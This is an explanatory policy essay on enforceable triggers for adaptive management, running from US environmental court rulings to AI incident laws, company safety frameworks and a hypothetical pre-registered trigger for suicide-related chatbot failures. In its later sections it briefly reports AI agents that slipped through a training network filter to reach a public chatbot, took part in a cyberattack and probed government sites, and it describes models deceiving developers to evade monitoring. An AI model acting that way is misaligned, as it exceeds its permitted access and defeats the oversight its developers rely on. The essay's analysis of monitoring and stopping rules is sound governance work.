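The court said that even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species might rule out adaptive management, while a larger risk of milder harm might still allow it. The board had also said that preventing a full ecological disaster was "hardly an appropriate safeguard", so the threshold for action had to be set at some lesser harm.

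### Building first and studying later

In the United States, opponents of a project usually sue under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a decision before making it, but not to choose the least harmful option.

In 1999 a court blocked one version of an off-road vehicle trail project in Washington State's Wenatchee National Forest and told the Forest Service to study how the whole trail system affected wildlife. The agency came back with a new version. Schultz and Nie (2012) explain in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* that the new assessment offered a general analysis and then proposed further study. In *Mountaineers v. U.S. Forest Service* (2006), Judge Ricardo Martinez called this a "build first, study later" approach and blocked the project permanently.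 According to HeraldNet's *Judge halts trail project in Wenatchee National Forest*, he acknowledged that the government had made a significant effort, but it had still not reviewed the entire system.

Both the salmon company and the Forest Service lacked data and promised to collect them. The company had to collect its data before it put anything in the water, and the council could stop the farms if the results were bad. The Forest Service would have opened the trail before collecting its data, so a finding of harm to wildlife would have come too late to inform the decision.

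### Can anyone enforce the promise?

When Schultz and Nie were writing, the only comprehensive review of US case law on adaptive management was by Ruhl and Fischman (2011), who coined "a/m-lite". Ruhl and Fischman examined 31 federal rulings and found that agencies had lost more than half, often because an agency wanted flexibility where the law required it to show that it would meet a standard. The table compares five plans, including one that the agency successfully defended.

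| Plan | What crossing a threshold led to | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Delta smelt, California (2007) | A working group could meet and suggest changes to another group | Rejected |
| Salmon and steelhead, California (2008) | Agencies had to find another way to comply and consult again before deciding the year's water deliveries | Triggers accepted |
| Snowmobiles in Yellowstone (2008) | The Park Service said the thresholds were only warnings | Rejected |
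| Columbia River dams (2011) | Agencies could choose from a list of "rapid response actions" | Rejected |
| Pinedale gas field, Wyoming (2011) | The Bureau of Land Management chose mitigation from a list | Upheld |

The two California cases are closely comparable because they concerned the same pair of water projects, and the same judge decided both under the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardize the survival of a listed species. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne*, the plan for the delta smelt, a small threatened fish, had triggers based on measurements such as the previous year's fish count. But when a trigger was reached, a working group would meet only if its members thought it necessary. The group could then recommend a change, but a separate management team could reject it. The judge ruled that this process was too uncertain to protect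 the fish.

In *Pacific Coast Federation of Fishermen's Associations v. Gutierrez* (2008), the plan required water in part of the river system to stay at or below 56 °F. If the water got warmer, the agencies had to look for another way to comply and consult the wildlife agency again before they could settle the year's water deliveries. These duties were legally binding because they were terms of the permission to kill a limited number of fish. The judge found faults elsewhere in the wildlife agency's opinion on the projects, but he accepted these triggers.

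The Columbia River plan used more sophisticated statistics than either. Its main trigger fired when the four-year average number of returning wild adult fish fell to a level with less than a 10 percent likelihood based on the historical record, and an earlier warning came at 20 percent. Averaging reduces false alarms but delays the response. If a steady run of fish halved in one year, the four-year average would fall by only an eighth.

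The State of Oregon, which joined the case against the plan, objected that the triggers would fire too late and would then lead to studies instead of help for the salmon. Judge James Redden rejected the plan because the agencies had not identified specific measures for the years after 2013 and the actions they relied on were not reasonably certain to happen. A good trigger formula could not make up for the missing actions. Redden said an agency could adjust a list of actions as circumstances changed but could not "simply promise to figure it all out in the future".

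The Park Service's temporary plan for Yellowstone allowed up to 720 snowmobiles a day and set clear thresholds for noise and air quality. Monitoring showed that the park exceeded these thresholds several times. The agency then adopted a new plan and argued that the thresholds had only ever been an early warning. Such "yellow-light" thresholds are legitimate, but the Park Service lost in court because it had described some of the noise as "major and adverse" and could not explain why that noise was acceptable or what level would be unacceptable. An agency can avoid this problem by labeling each threshold in advance as a warning or a limit.

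### Why did the Pinedale plan survive?

At Pinedale, as on the Columbia River, the agency could choose its response from a list. The conservation group that sued also argued that the Bureau had not carried out adaptive management it had already committed to, according to The Herald Times' *Court rules in favor of energy development*. The D.C. Circuit (2011), a federal appeals court, still ruled for the Bureau.

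The main difference was the law behind each plan, and a loosely worded trigger that fails under one law can pass under another. On the Columbia, the agencies had to show that the dams would not jeopardize listed salmon. Pinedale's mule deer had no such protection. The Bureau only had to prevent "unnecessary or undue degradation" of the land, a much looser standard. The court found enough evidence that it would, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2011), and described NEPA as "essentially procedural". In 2009 a lower court had also allowed the Bureau to rely on adaptive management at another Wyoming gas project, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2009).

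A plan that survives in court may still be unenforceable, because the court decides only whether the agency was allowed to adopt it. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, a 2004 case about off-road vehicles in Utah, the US Supreme Court made it much harder for outsiders to force an agency to carry out its plan. The Bureau of Land Management had written in a land use plan that it would monitor the vehicles and close areas "if warranted". The Court held that such statements usually express priorities, and that a general commitment to monitor is not a specific action that a judge can order.

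### How to write a trigger that binds

The rulings suggest that a trigger needs at least a specific action and a deadline. In a 2002 case about Fort Huachuca, an Army base in Arizona, the Army had three years to work out how to save water for protected species, but no target for how much to save or by when. The judge called the measures "merely suggestions". The judge in the smelt case relied on that ruling when he said that mitigation must be specific, certain to occur and subject to deadlines or other enforceable obligations.

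Whoever makes the promise must also have the power to keep it. Much of the water that the Army hoped to save was on land it didn't control, so its plan depended on others cooperating. A company that promised to withdraw an open-weight AI model if it proved harmful would likewise depend on the cooperation of people who had already downloaded it.

The most effective approach is to make monitoring a condition of something the operator wants, so that the operator has to wait if nobody collects the data. Schultz and Nie cite the legal scholar Eric Biber, who found that judges rarely order an agency to monitor but are more willing to stop it from selling timber or building a road until it has done the monitoring it promised. Environmental groups have successfully challenged grazing leases on the ground that the land use plan required monitoring before the Bureau could approve them. The salmon farms'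 feed increases and California's yearly water deliveries worked in a similar way.

The Bureau of Land Management's 2006 grazing rules barred officials from correcting a rancher's harmful practices until monitoring showed that a change was needed, yet the Bureau did not have the money or staff for even minimal monitoring. Under a rule like that, harmful practices can continue because no one has collected the data needed to stop them.

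Judges do not always require binding commitments. In 2009 a district judge kept Yellowstone's grizzly bears on the endangered species list partly because the plan to protect them relied on guidelines, monitoring and good intentions. An appeals court reversed him on that point in 2011, although it kept the bears listed for another reason.

### Who measures, and who pays?

Courts seldom examine how well an agency monitors, as long as it does some monitoring, so the plan has to specify who will do the work and who will pay. Monitoring is expensive and easy to cut. Under the Northwest Forest Plan, which covers federal forests in the Pacific Northwest, monitoring cost more than $50 million over ten years.

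Planners have tended to take more care over mitigation than monitoring. A 1999 review led by the ecologist Peter Kareiva looked at habitat conservation plans, in which landowners agree to protect a species in return for permission to harm some of its members. The review found that 98 percent of the plans named a source of money for mitigation and 77 percent set aside significant funds at the start, but barely half had a clear monitoring program.

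An agency can secure the money by refusing to start a project without it. Schultz and Nie describe Army rules that barred a project from starting until the Army had either fully funded the mitigation or analyzed what would happen without the money. An agency can also reserve a share of the budget, as one national forest in Arizona did when it committed 3 percent of project costs to monitoring.

An operator that pays for monitoring may gain influence over the results. At Pinedale, the gas companies that paid for the monitoring also helped to plan it and write the contracts, which led critics to accuse them of trying to shape the science. Agencies have biases too, because an official who has approved a project may read ambiguous data as support for that decision. Schultz and Nie therefore recommend an oversight board with members from several parties, so that nobody with a stake in the results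 controls the monitoring alone. The New Zealand arrangement comes close to this, because an independent person writes the report, an expert panel reviews it and the council approves it. Nie and Schultz add that a plan should state at the outset who will interpret the data, which is easy to overlook in a dispute over who will collect them.

### Can a binding plan still learn?

Managers use adaptive management because they don't understand the system well, so Schultz and Nie question whether they can be trusted to choose the right number and response for a trigger in advance. A binding rule could lock in an early mistake. The duck managers had to rebuild their models in 2002, and a law requiring them to keep the original four would have made their decisions worse.

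Ordinary US law gives agencies some room to change course. In 2008 an appeals court let the Army Corps of Engineers change its spring water releases on the Missouri River without a new environmental impact statement, the full form of NEPA review, because the effects were within the range it had already studied. But in 2006 another appeals court ruled against the Bureau of Land Management for ending its protection of the red tree vole, a small forest rodent in the Pacific Northwest. The Bureau had said in an earlier study that it would probably need about five years of data before making any change, but it downgraded the vole's status after its first annual review and removed the protection about a year later. The judges worried that an agency could otherwise escape review by writing a plan that "contemplates" almost any future change.

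Craig and Ruhl (2014), in *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, argue that this system still discourages learning. An agency has to predict a decision's effects in great detail, take public comments and then defend itself in court, so it has little reason to reopen the decision, even if the predictions turn out to be wrong. Benson (2009), in *Integrating Adaptive Management and Oil and Gas Development*, made a similar complaint about the law, using Pinedale as the case study.

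Craig and Ruhl propose a model statute that would create an "adaptive management track". An agency on this track would first adopt a plan with goals, standards and a monitoring program, then carry it out and adjust its methods as results came in, with special provision for emergencies. At a scheduled "pause point" it would review the evidence and begin another round. The statute would limit when the agency could rewrite the plan and when opponents could challenge it, so that not every adjustment led to new comments and lawsuits. Craig and Ruhl stress that most agency decisions do not belong on this track.

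The proposal would make learning easier, but it would give the public less chance to object between pause points, so opponents' protection would depend on how specific the plan was. An agency that wrote a vague plan would gain freedom and give up very little. Craig and Ruhl's track therefore needs firm triggers more than the existing system does.

A plan can be binding and still allow learning if it fixes the right things. Brian Preston, the Australian judge whose phrase the New Zealand court borrowed, explained in a case about a limestone quarry that adaptive management has a fixed goal but can change its methods within defined limits. A plan could also fix the minimum response and the date of the next review. At that review, the agency could change a threshold, provided it published the evidence and its reasons. Until then, the operator would have to comply with the existing threshold,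 so it could not avoid responding by claiming the threshold was flawed once it was crossed.

### What changed in 2025

Two changes in 2025 made it harder to enforce promises through NEPA. In May the US Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had found that the environmental review included too little about the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The justices unanimously reversed that decision. They told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope and detail of a review. They also said that a flaw in a review does not automatically require a court to cancel the approval.

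The *Mountaineers* case would probably be harder to win now. It depended on whether the Forest Service had to study the whole trail system, and judges would leave much of that choice to the agency. An agency that did no study at all would still be breaking the law.

In the other change, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its national regulations for environmental reviews, effective April 2025. Those regulations had required agencies to carry out any mitigation they committed to in a decision. Schultz and Nie cite two cases in which courts relied on that requirement to treat such commitments as binding, although other courts had disagreed. Each agency now follows its own procedures, so anyone who wants to enforce a commitment has to find a duty to carry it out in those procedures or in another law.

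Neither change affects the ban on jeopardizing listed species, which was the basis for the California and Columbia River rulings. They also don't cancel the conditions of a permit, lease or contract. Opponents who negotiate a trigger today should therefore try to get it written into one of those documents, as the conditions for California's salmon were, and not only into the environmental review.

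## What triggers do AI deployments have now?

Most companies need no permit to release an AI model, so regulators can't attach permit conditions like those for New Zealand's salmon farms. Instead, incident laws apply after a serious event, such as a death, and company safety frameworks apply when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. Rules based on a measured rate of harm, like Oregon's thresholds for bat deaths, hardly exist for AI.

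### Reporting a serious incident

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed incident rules. Article 72 requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, to follow a monitoring plan and collect data on how the system performs throughout its life. The article sets no thresholds, so the provider decides what counts as a bad result. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to a national authority. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the deadline depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

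The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, and the authority has seven days from the report to take its own measures, which can include a recall. But the Act doesn't specify which action a given incident requires. One provider might respond to a death by withdrawing its system and another by adding a warning. The duty to report also depends on at least a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm, which can be as hard to establish as the gas field's effect on deer.

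These deadlines apply to hardly anyone yet. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products covered by their own safety laws.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a separate part of the Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply. Developers who sign it accept similar reporting deadlines, plus a five-day deadline for serious security breaches such as the theft of a model's parameters. They also agree to define in advance how much risk they will accept and, if a model exceeds that level, to restrict it, withdraw it or take some other suitable measure. This is close to a trigger, but each developer chooses its own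 threshold and has wide discretion over the response.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
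- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last can occur before anyone has been hurt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts the same definition.

| Rule | Deadline for the report | What else must follow | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | An investigation and unspecified corrective action | National authorities |
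| EU code of practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Follow-up reports, and measures if the risk exceeds the developer's own limit | European Commission, under the Act |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Nothing beyond the developer's own published framework | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Nothing beyond the developer's own published framework | State attorney general |

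The two state laws therefore require a report but no particular action. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if they don't follow it. This provision could matter more than the reporting rule, because if a company wrote a precise trigger into its framework, California could enforce it.

Incident laws also miss harm that is widespread but mild, for example if a chatbot made ten million people slightly lonelier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison which found that neither SB 53 nor the EU Act has a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. Neither law requires companies to report near misses.

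Schwab and colleagues studied the European Union and 19 countries that have no leading AI developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI models had the power to act on their findings. Similarly, the working group for California's delta smelt could only recommend changes to another team.

### Who notices when a system fails?

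*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) compares 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, with the duties in the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US framework. The researchers used software to search the incident reports for keywords about monitoring, notification and withdrawal. They found no evidence of the monitoring required by Article 72 of the AI Act in 77.1 percent of cases. They judged the Act's reporting duty, Article 73, relevant to some of the incidents, and found no sign of a formal report in 82.9 percent of those.

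These figures don't show that companies broke the law. The sample begins in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act, and includes incidents from around the world. A company may also have monitored its system carefully without any journalist mentioning it. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of public evidence doesn't prove a violation.

The comparison they put most weight on is weak evidence on whether monitoring leads to better conduct. Companies complied at least partly with Article 72 in 87.5 percent of the incidents they found themselves and in 5.3 percent of those that outsiders found. But the test for compliance included how the company learned of the incident, so incidents found by a company's own monitoring were likely to count as compliant from the start.

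Their simpler counts are more informative. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5 percent) through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts revealed the rest. This probably understates what companies detect, because problems they find and fix quietly may never reach a public database. By contrast, in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, automated monitors reported most incidents and people reported the other 38.3 percent. Those incidents were technical failures in running the services, which software can detect far more easily than harm to a user.

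Mumtaz and colleagues also found that in 57.5 percent of incidents someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system, typically after the harm and under outside pressure. So companies often act when a system fails, but a news story is more likely to prompt them than a threshold is.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

The largest developers have written triggers based on what a model can do, which can fire before anyone has been harmed. Each company tests its models for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reaches a certain level, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the elements these policies shared in 2025.

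Anthropic has since weakened its version. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause training if it could not implement the required safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with a more conditional one, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development. It also added regular public risk reports, some with outside review. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some of its work that summer, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause.

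Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels." It calls for a review of a model's safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. Since September 2025, it has also called for these reviews before some large internal deployments, because a model that can speed up AI research may be dangerous even if it is never released.

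OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". The company won't release a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a "Critical" capability, it must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

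OpenAI's trigger for Critical capabilities fired in 2026. On August 7 the company concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began monitoring all use of Astra with software tools and required its strictest security for work on the model. Many tasks stayed on hold until they met the new standard. On September 1 the company confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

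This trigger worked better than the one at Pinedale because it changed how the company handled the model itself. But it is less precise, because the threshold is a description and someone has to judge whether a model meets it. The company makes that judgment, and it earns money from releasing the model. Outsiders have limited ways to check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program appears much more restrictive.

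It is also unclear how much of the Preparedness Framework a state could enforce. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. That document describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that sometimes go beyond what the law requires. If the separate document is the one that counts under SB 53, OpenAI could probably break a stricter promise in the Preparedness Framework without a penalty under that law.

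### A capability limit for every developer

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the website ai-today.org, notes that the proposal leaves open both the first limit and what a developer must do to pass it. OpenAI argues for a common rule on the grounds that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. Anthropic had used much the same reasoning in February to drop its promise to pause.

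OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in a test passage (strictly, words and parts of words), and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. A model that always assigned the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If that probability rose to one in four, the perplexity would fall to 4. Perplexity is a single number and takes little compute to calculate.

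But perplexity can miss abilities that a model gains from reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards it for success. This can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to a perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable this way.

That would be a bad outcome, because the work OpenAI paused in August for safety reasons was reinforcement learning. This is a serious weakness in any limit based on perplexity alone. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other tests, but much depends on which tests it chooses, and it has not settled them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had recommended in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that anyone who sets a threshold for AI should also be able to replace the measure behind it.

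### Did a rule compel anyone to stop?

OpenAI has stopped work on its models several times. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes one case. The company had let some staff use a model built for long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It paused access and used what it had learned to develop new tests. This is adaptive management in the full sense, because monitoring changed both what the company did and how it would predict failures. In August 2026, OpenAI announced it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after one of its AI agents was involved in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

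The August announcement included a rule for when to pause activity in the future. Automated monitors watch models during training and testing, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

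OpenAI's rule has all three parts of a trigger, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. By contrast, Dalthorp and Huso's short-term trigger lets the turbines run until the farm is 99 percent likely to be over its permitted rate. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The rule can still miss harm because the monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is trying to do.

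The new safeguards were tested on September 20, when OpenAI was training an agent to find information using a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent looked for other ways to get the answer, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools.

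The August rule would have called for stopping the one run if staff could not dismiss the alert. It did not call for the much wider pause that OpenAI decided on afterward. The timing also suggests that nobody had a rule for the wider pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates it from September 20 to October 1, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company decided on Friday, September 25, to halt development, hours after disclosing separate incidents involving government websites.

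The conditions for resuming were also loose. OpenAI promised to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more "red-teaming", in which people or models try to break the system. It did not say what result would be good enough. Condon reports that the company expects to have to pause again, which is a good reason to write down what should trigger the next pause and what should end it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any such training run, though it describes a full safety case as an aspiration.

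Probably no law required any of this. The September 20 incident led to one of the longest pauses of the year, but California probably could not have made the company report it. Nobody was hurt, and finding a hole in a network filter probably doesn't count as deceiving the developer under SB 53.

OpenAI has since made stopping faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output in the company's research clusters within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also halts if the system breaks down. If the alert and the staff's review each take the full 30 minutes before that decision, the total response time is still about an hour. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically, without a human decision, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*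 (2026).

These stopping rules protect against models that misbehave inside the company. They don't commit OpenAI to restricting a public chatbot if it harms too many users.

### Cruise loses its permits

Unlike most AI deployments, driverless cars need permits, and a California regulator has used that power to stop a company. On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately. It judged the cars unsafe for public use and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed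 this.

Existing state regulations allowed the department to suspend a permit if it found an unreasonable risk to the public, but they did not require a suspension after any set number of crashes. The department used its discretion and acted in 22 days. At Pinedale, the Bureau of Land Management took about a year to present a response after its trigger was met. The department had an advantage over the Bureau because Cruise needed permits to operate legally, and the department could withdraw them immediately.

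A trigger based only on crash rates might have left Cruise on the road, because the company had published figures suggesting that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. The dragging revealed a specific fault in how the cars behaved after a collision, and the dispute over the video gave officials a reason to doubt what the company told them, but neither problem would have shown up in a crash rate. Kolt and colleagues' argument for leaving regulators room to use their judgment is persuasive here, and a regulator with a numerical trigger should also keep a general power to act.

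### Permission in stages

A regulator that controls permits can also relax oversight gradually. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit, with three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 through 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

The first stage is well designed because it lets the state measure the error rate while a physician can still catch errors before they reach patients. But if moving to the next stage depends only on the number of patients, poor results will not delay it. The salmon farms, by contrast, had to comply with every environmental limit before each increase in feed.

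If the physician finds no errors among the 100 patients in the first stage, the state can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below about 3 percent, but not that it is below 1 percent. The calculation is the same as for searchers who find no carcasses. With a true error rate of $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. For 100 patients, this falls to 5 percent when $p$ is 2.95 percent.

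| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 patients | Chance of no errors in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 5% | Under 0.001% |

This assumes that the physician notices every error. If the physician misses three in ten, a clean record of 100 patients rules out only error rates above about 4.2 percent. If one patient in 200 has a condition that makes a treatment unsafe, there is also a 61 percent chance that none of the first 100 has it.

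The state could turn the first stage into a trigger by moving to the second only if the physician finds no more than one error in 100 patients. That rule would hold back 96 percent of systems with a 5 percent error rate, but also 26 percent of systems with a 1 percent error rate, a rate the state might consider acceptable for acne creams.

The weekly checks also need a numerical trigger. Suppose the physician reviews 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, perhaps after an update. Over ten weeks the physician would find, on average, four errors instead of two. A trigger set at five errors would catch the change only 37 percent of the time, and it would fire 5 percent of the time if nothing had changed.

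### The missing rule

None of the laws and company frameworks above commits anyone to a particular action when the measured rate of harm in public use reaches a set level. Schwab and colleagues did not look specifically for rules of this kind, so one may exist in the jurisdictions they studied. US rules for updating AI medical devices come fairly close. They let a manufacturer agree on performance limits with the regulator in advance, but those limits apply to tests of a planned change rather than to harm measured in public use.

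Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results, but it doesn't require any particular action in response to them. The auditor divides the rate at which a tool selects each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 18 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The city could have used an existing threshold, since federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination.

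The lack of reliable public data on harm rates is one obstacle to a harm-rate trigger. According to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite, the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent. But people also used AI more in 2025, and journalists may have reported its failures more often. Nobody can tell whether the average conversation became more dangerous without knowing how much people used each system and what share of the harm was reported. Providers know how many conversations their systems hold but have no general duty to publish that number alongside a count of harms.

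Software companies do use triggers based on rates, but for a different purpose. Google's engineers popularized the "error budget", which sets how often a service may fail. A service that aims to answer 99.9 percent of requests correctly can fail 100,000 times in 100 million requests. Under the sample policy in their *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), if a service exceeds its budget over four weeks, its team must halt all releases except urgent fixes until the service is back within its target. An AI provider could adopt a similar policy for harmful answers, but these would be harder to count. Servers log most failed requests automatically, while a provider may never learn that a user followed dangerous medical advice.

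## What would a pre-registered trigger for an AI deployment contain?

Microsoft already uses automatic triggers for technical failures in its AI cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that alerts engineers if more than 4 percent of a service's calls fail within an hour. A trigger for harmful answers could have the same structure, but the software would have to estimate which conversations contained them.

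A company could also pre-register its trigger, which means publishing it or filing it with an outside body before release. Medical researchers do this with clinical trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless it was registered before patients enrolled, which makes it harder for researchers to switch to a more flattering measure once they know the results. A company could still change its trigger, but outsiders would see the change and could ask why.

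This hypothetical example concerns a hosted chat assistant that holds ten million conversations a day. It covers one harm, in which a user describes a plan or intention to die by suicide and the assistant encourages it or fails to discourage it.

### How common are these conversations?

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

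| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week among one billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The last column assumes that the 2025 rates still hold. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion. The groups overlap. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

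These figures count people in distress, most of whom the chatbot may not have harmed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the chatbot's contribution. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that risked distorting a user's beliefs or values or leading the user to act against them. According to Anthropic, the most common severe form was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, found in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. This still measures only potential harm, because nobody followed the users afterward.

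The rates in the example are invented because neither company's figures include how often the assistant gives a bad answer to a suicidal user in everyday use, which is the most important number for this trigger. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and an improved model had cut such answers by 65 percent, but did not give the rate before or after. In its tests, the updated model failed in 9 percent of conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were difficult.

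### The trigger, field by field

The US standards agency, NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI after release and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes a field without agreed methods. Participants wanted baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would set off a correction or review. They also said it was often unclear what to measure, what to do after detecting an anomaly and who had the power to act. A trigger has to specify all of these for at least one harm.

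| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | A user explicitly describes a suicidal plan or intention, and the assistant encourages it, helps with it or fails to discourage it |
| Unit | One conversation, counting at most one per account per week |
| Baseline | The previous version failed in 2 percent of at-risk conversations over the eight weeks before release |
| Measurement | Software flags possible at-risk conversations, and people read a random sample of the flags, large enough to confirm about 100 real cases a day |
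| Known errors | The software misses about one at-risk conversation in ten, and most of its flags are false |
| Main threshold | The assistant fails in 3 percent of at-risk conversations |
| Second threshold | An estimated 1,000 failing conversations in four weeks |
| Test | A sequential test with $\alpha$ = 0.05; a new one starts every week and runs for four weeks |
| Step 1 | Within 24 hours of the main threshold firing, the company sends at-risk conversations to the previous version and informs the outside body |
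| Step 2 | If the measured rate over the next 14 days is above 3 percent, the company returns all users to the previous version within 48 hours |
| Step 3 | If the rate is still above 3 percent after another 14 days, the assistant answers at-risk users only with a fixed message that clinicians have written |
| If the second threshold fires | The company publishes a plan for reducing the total within 30 days |
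| Reversion trigger | A trial on a random fifth of users shows that a repaired version fails in less than 3 percent of at-risk conversations |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety must carry out each step and may go further; only an outside panel of clinicians can approve a delay |
| Where lodged | The company's published safety framework (which California could enforce) and a regulator, with confidential details held by an independent auditor |

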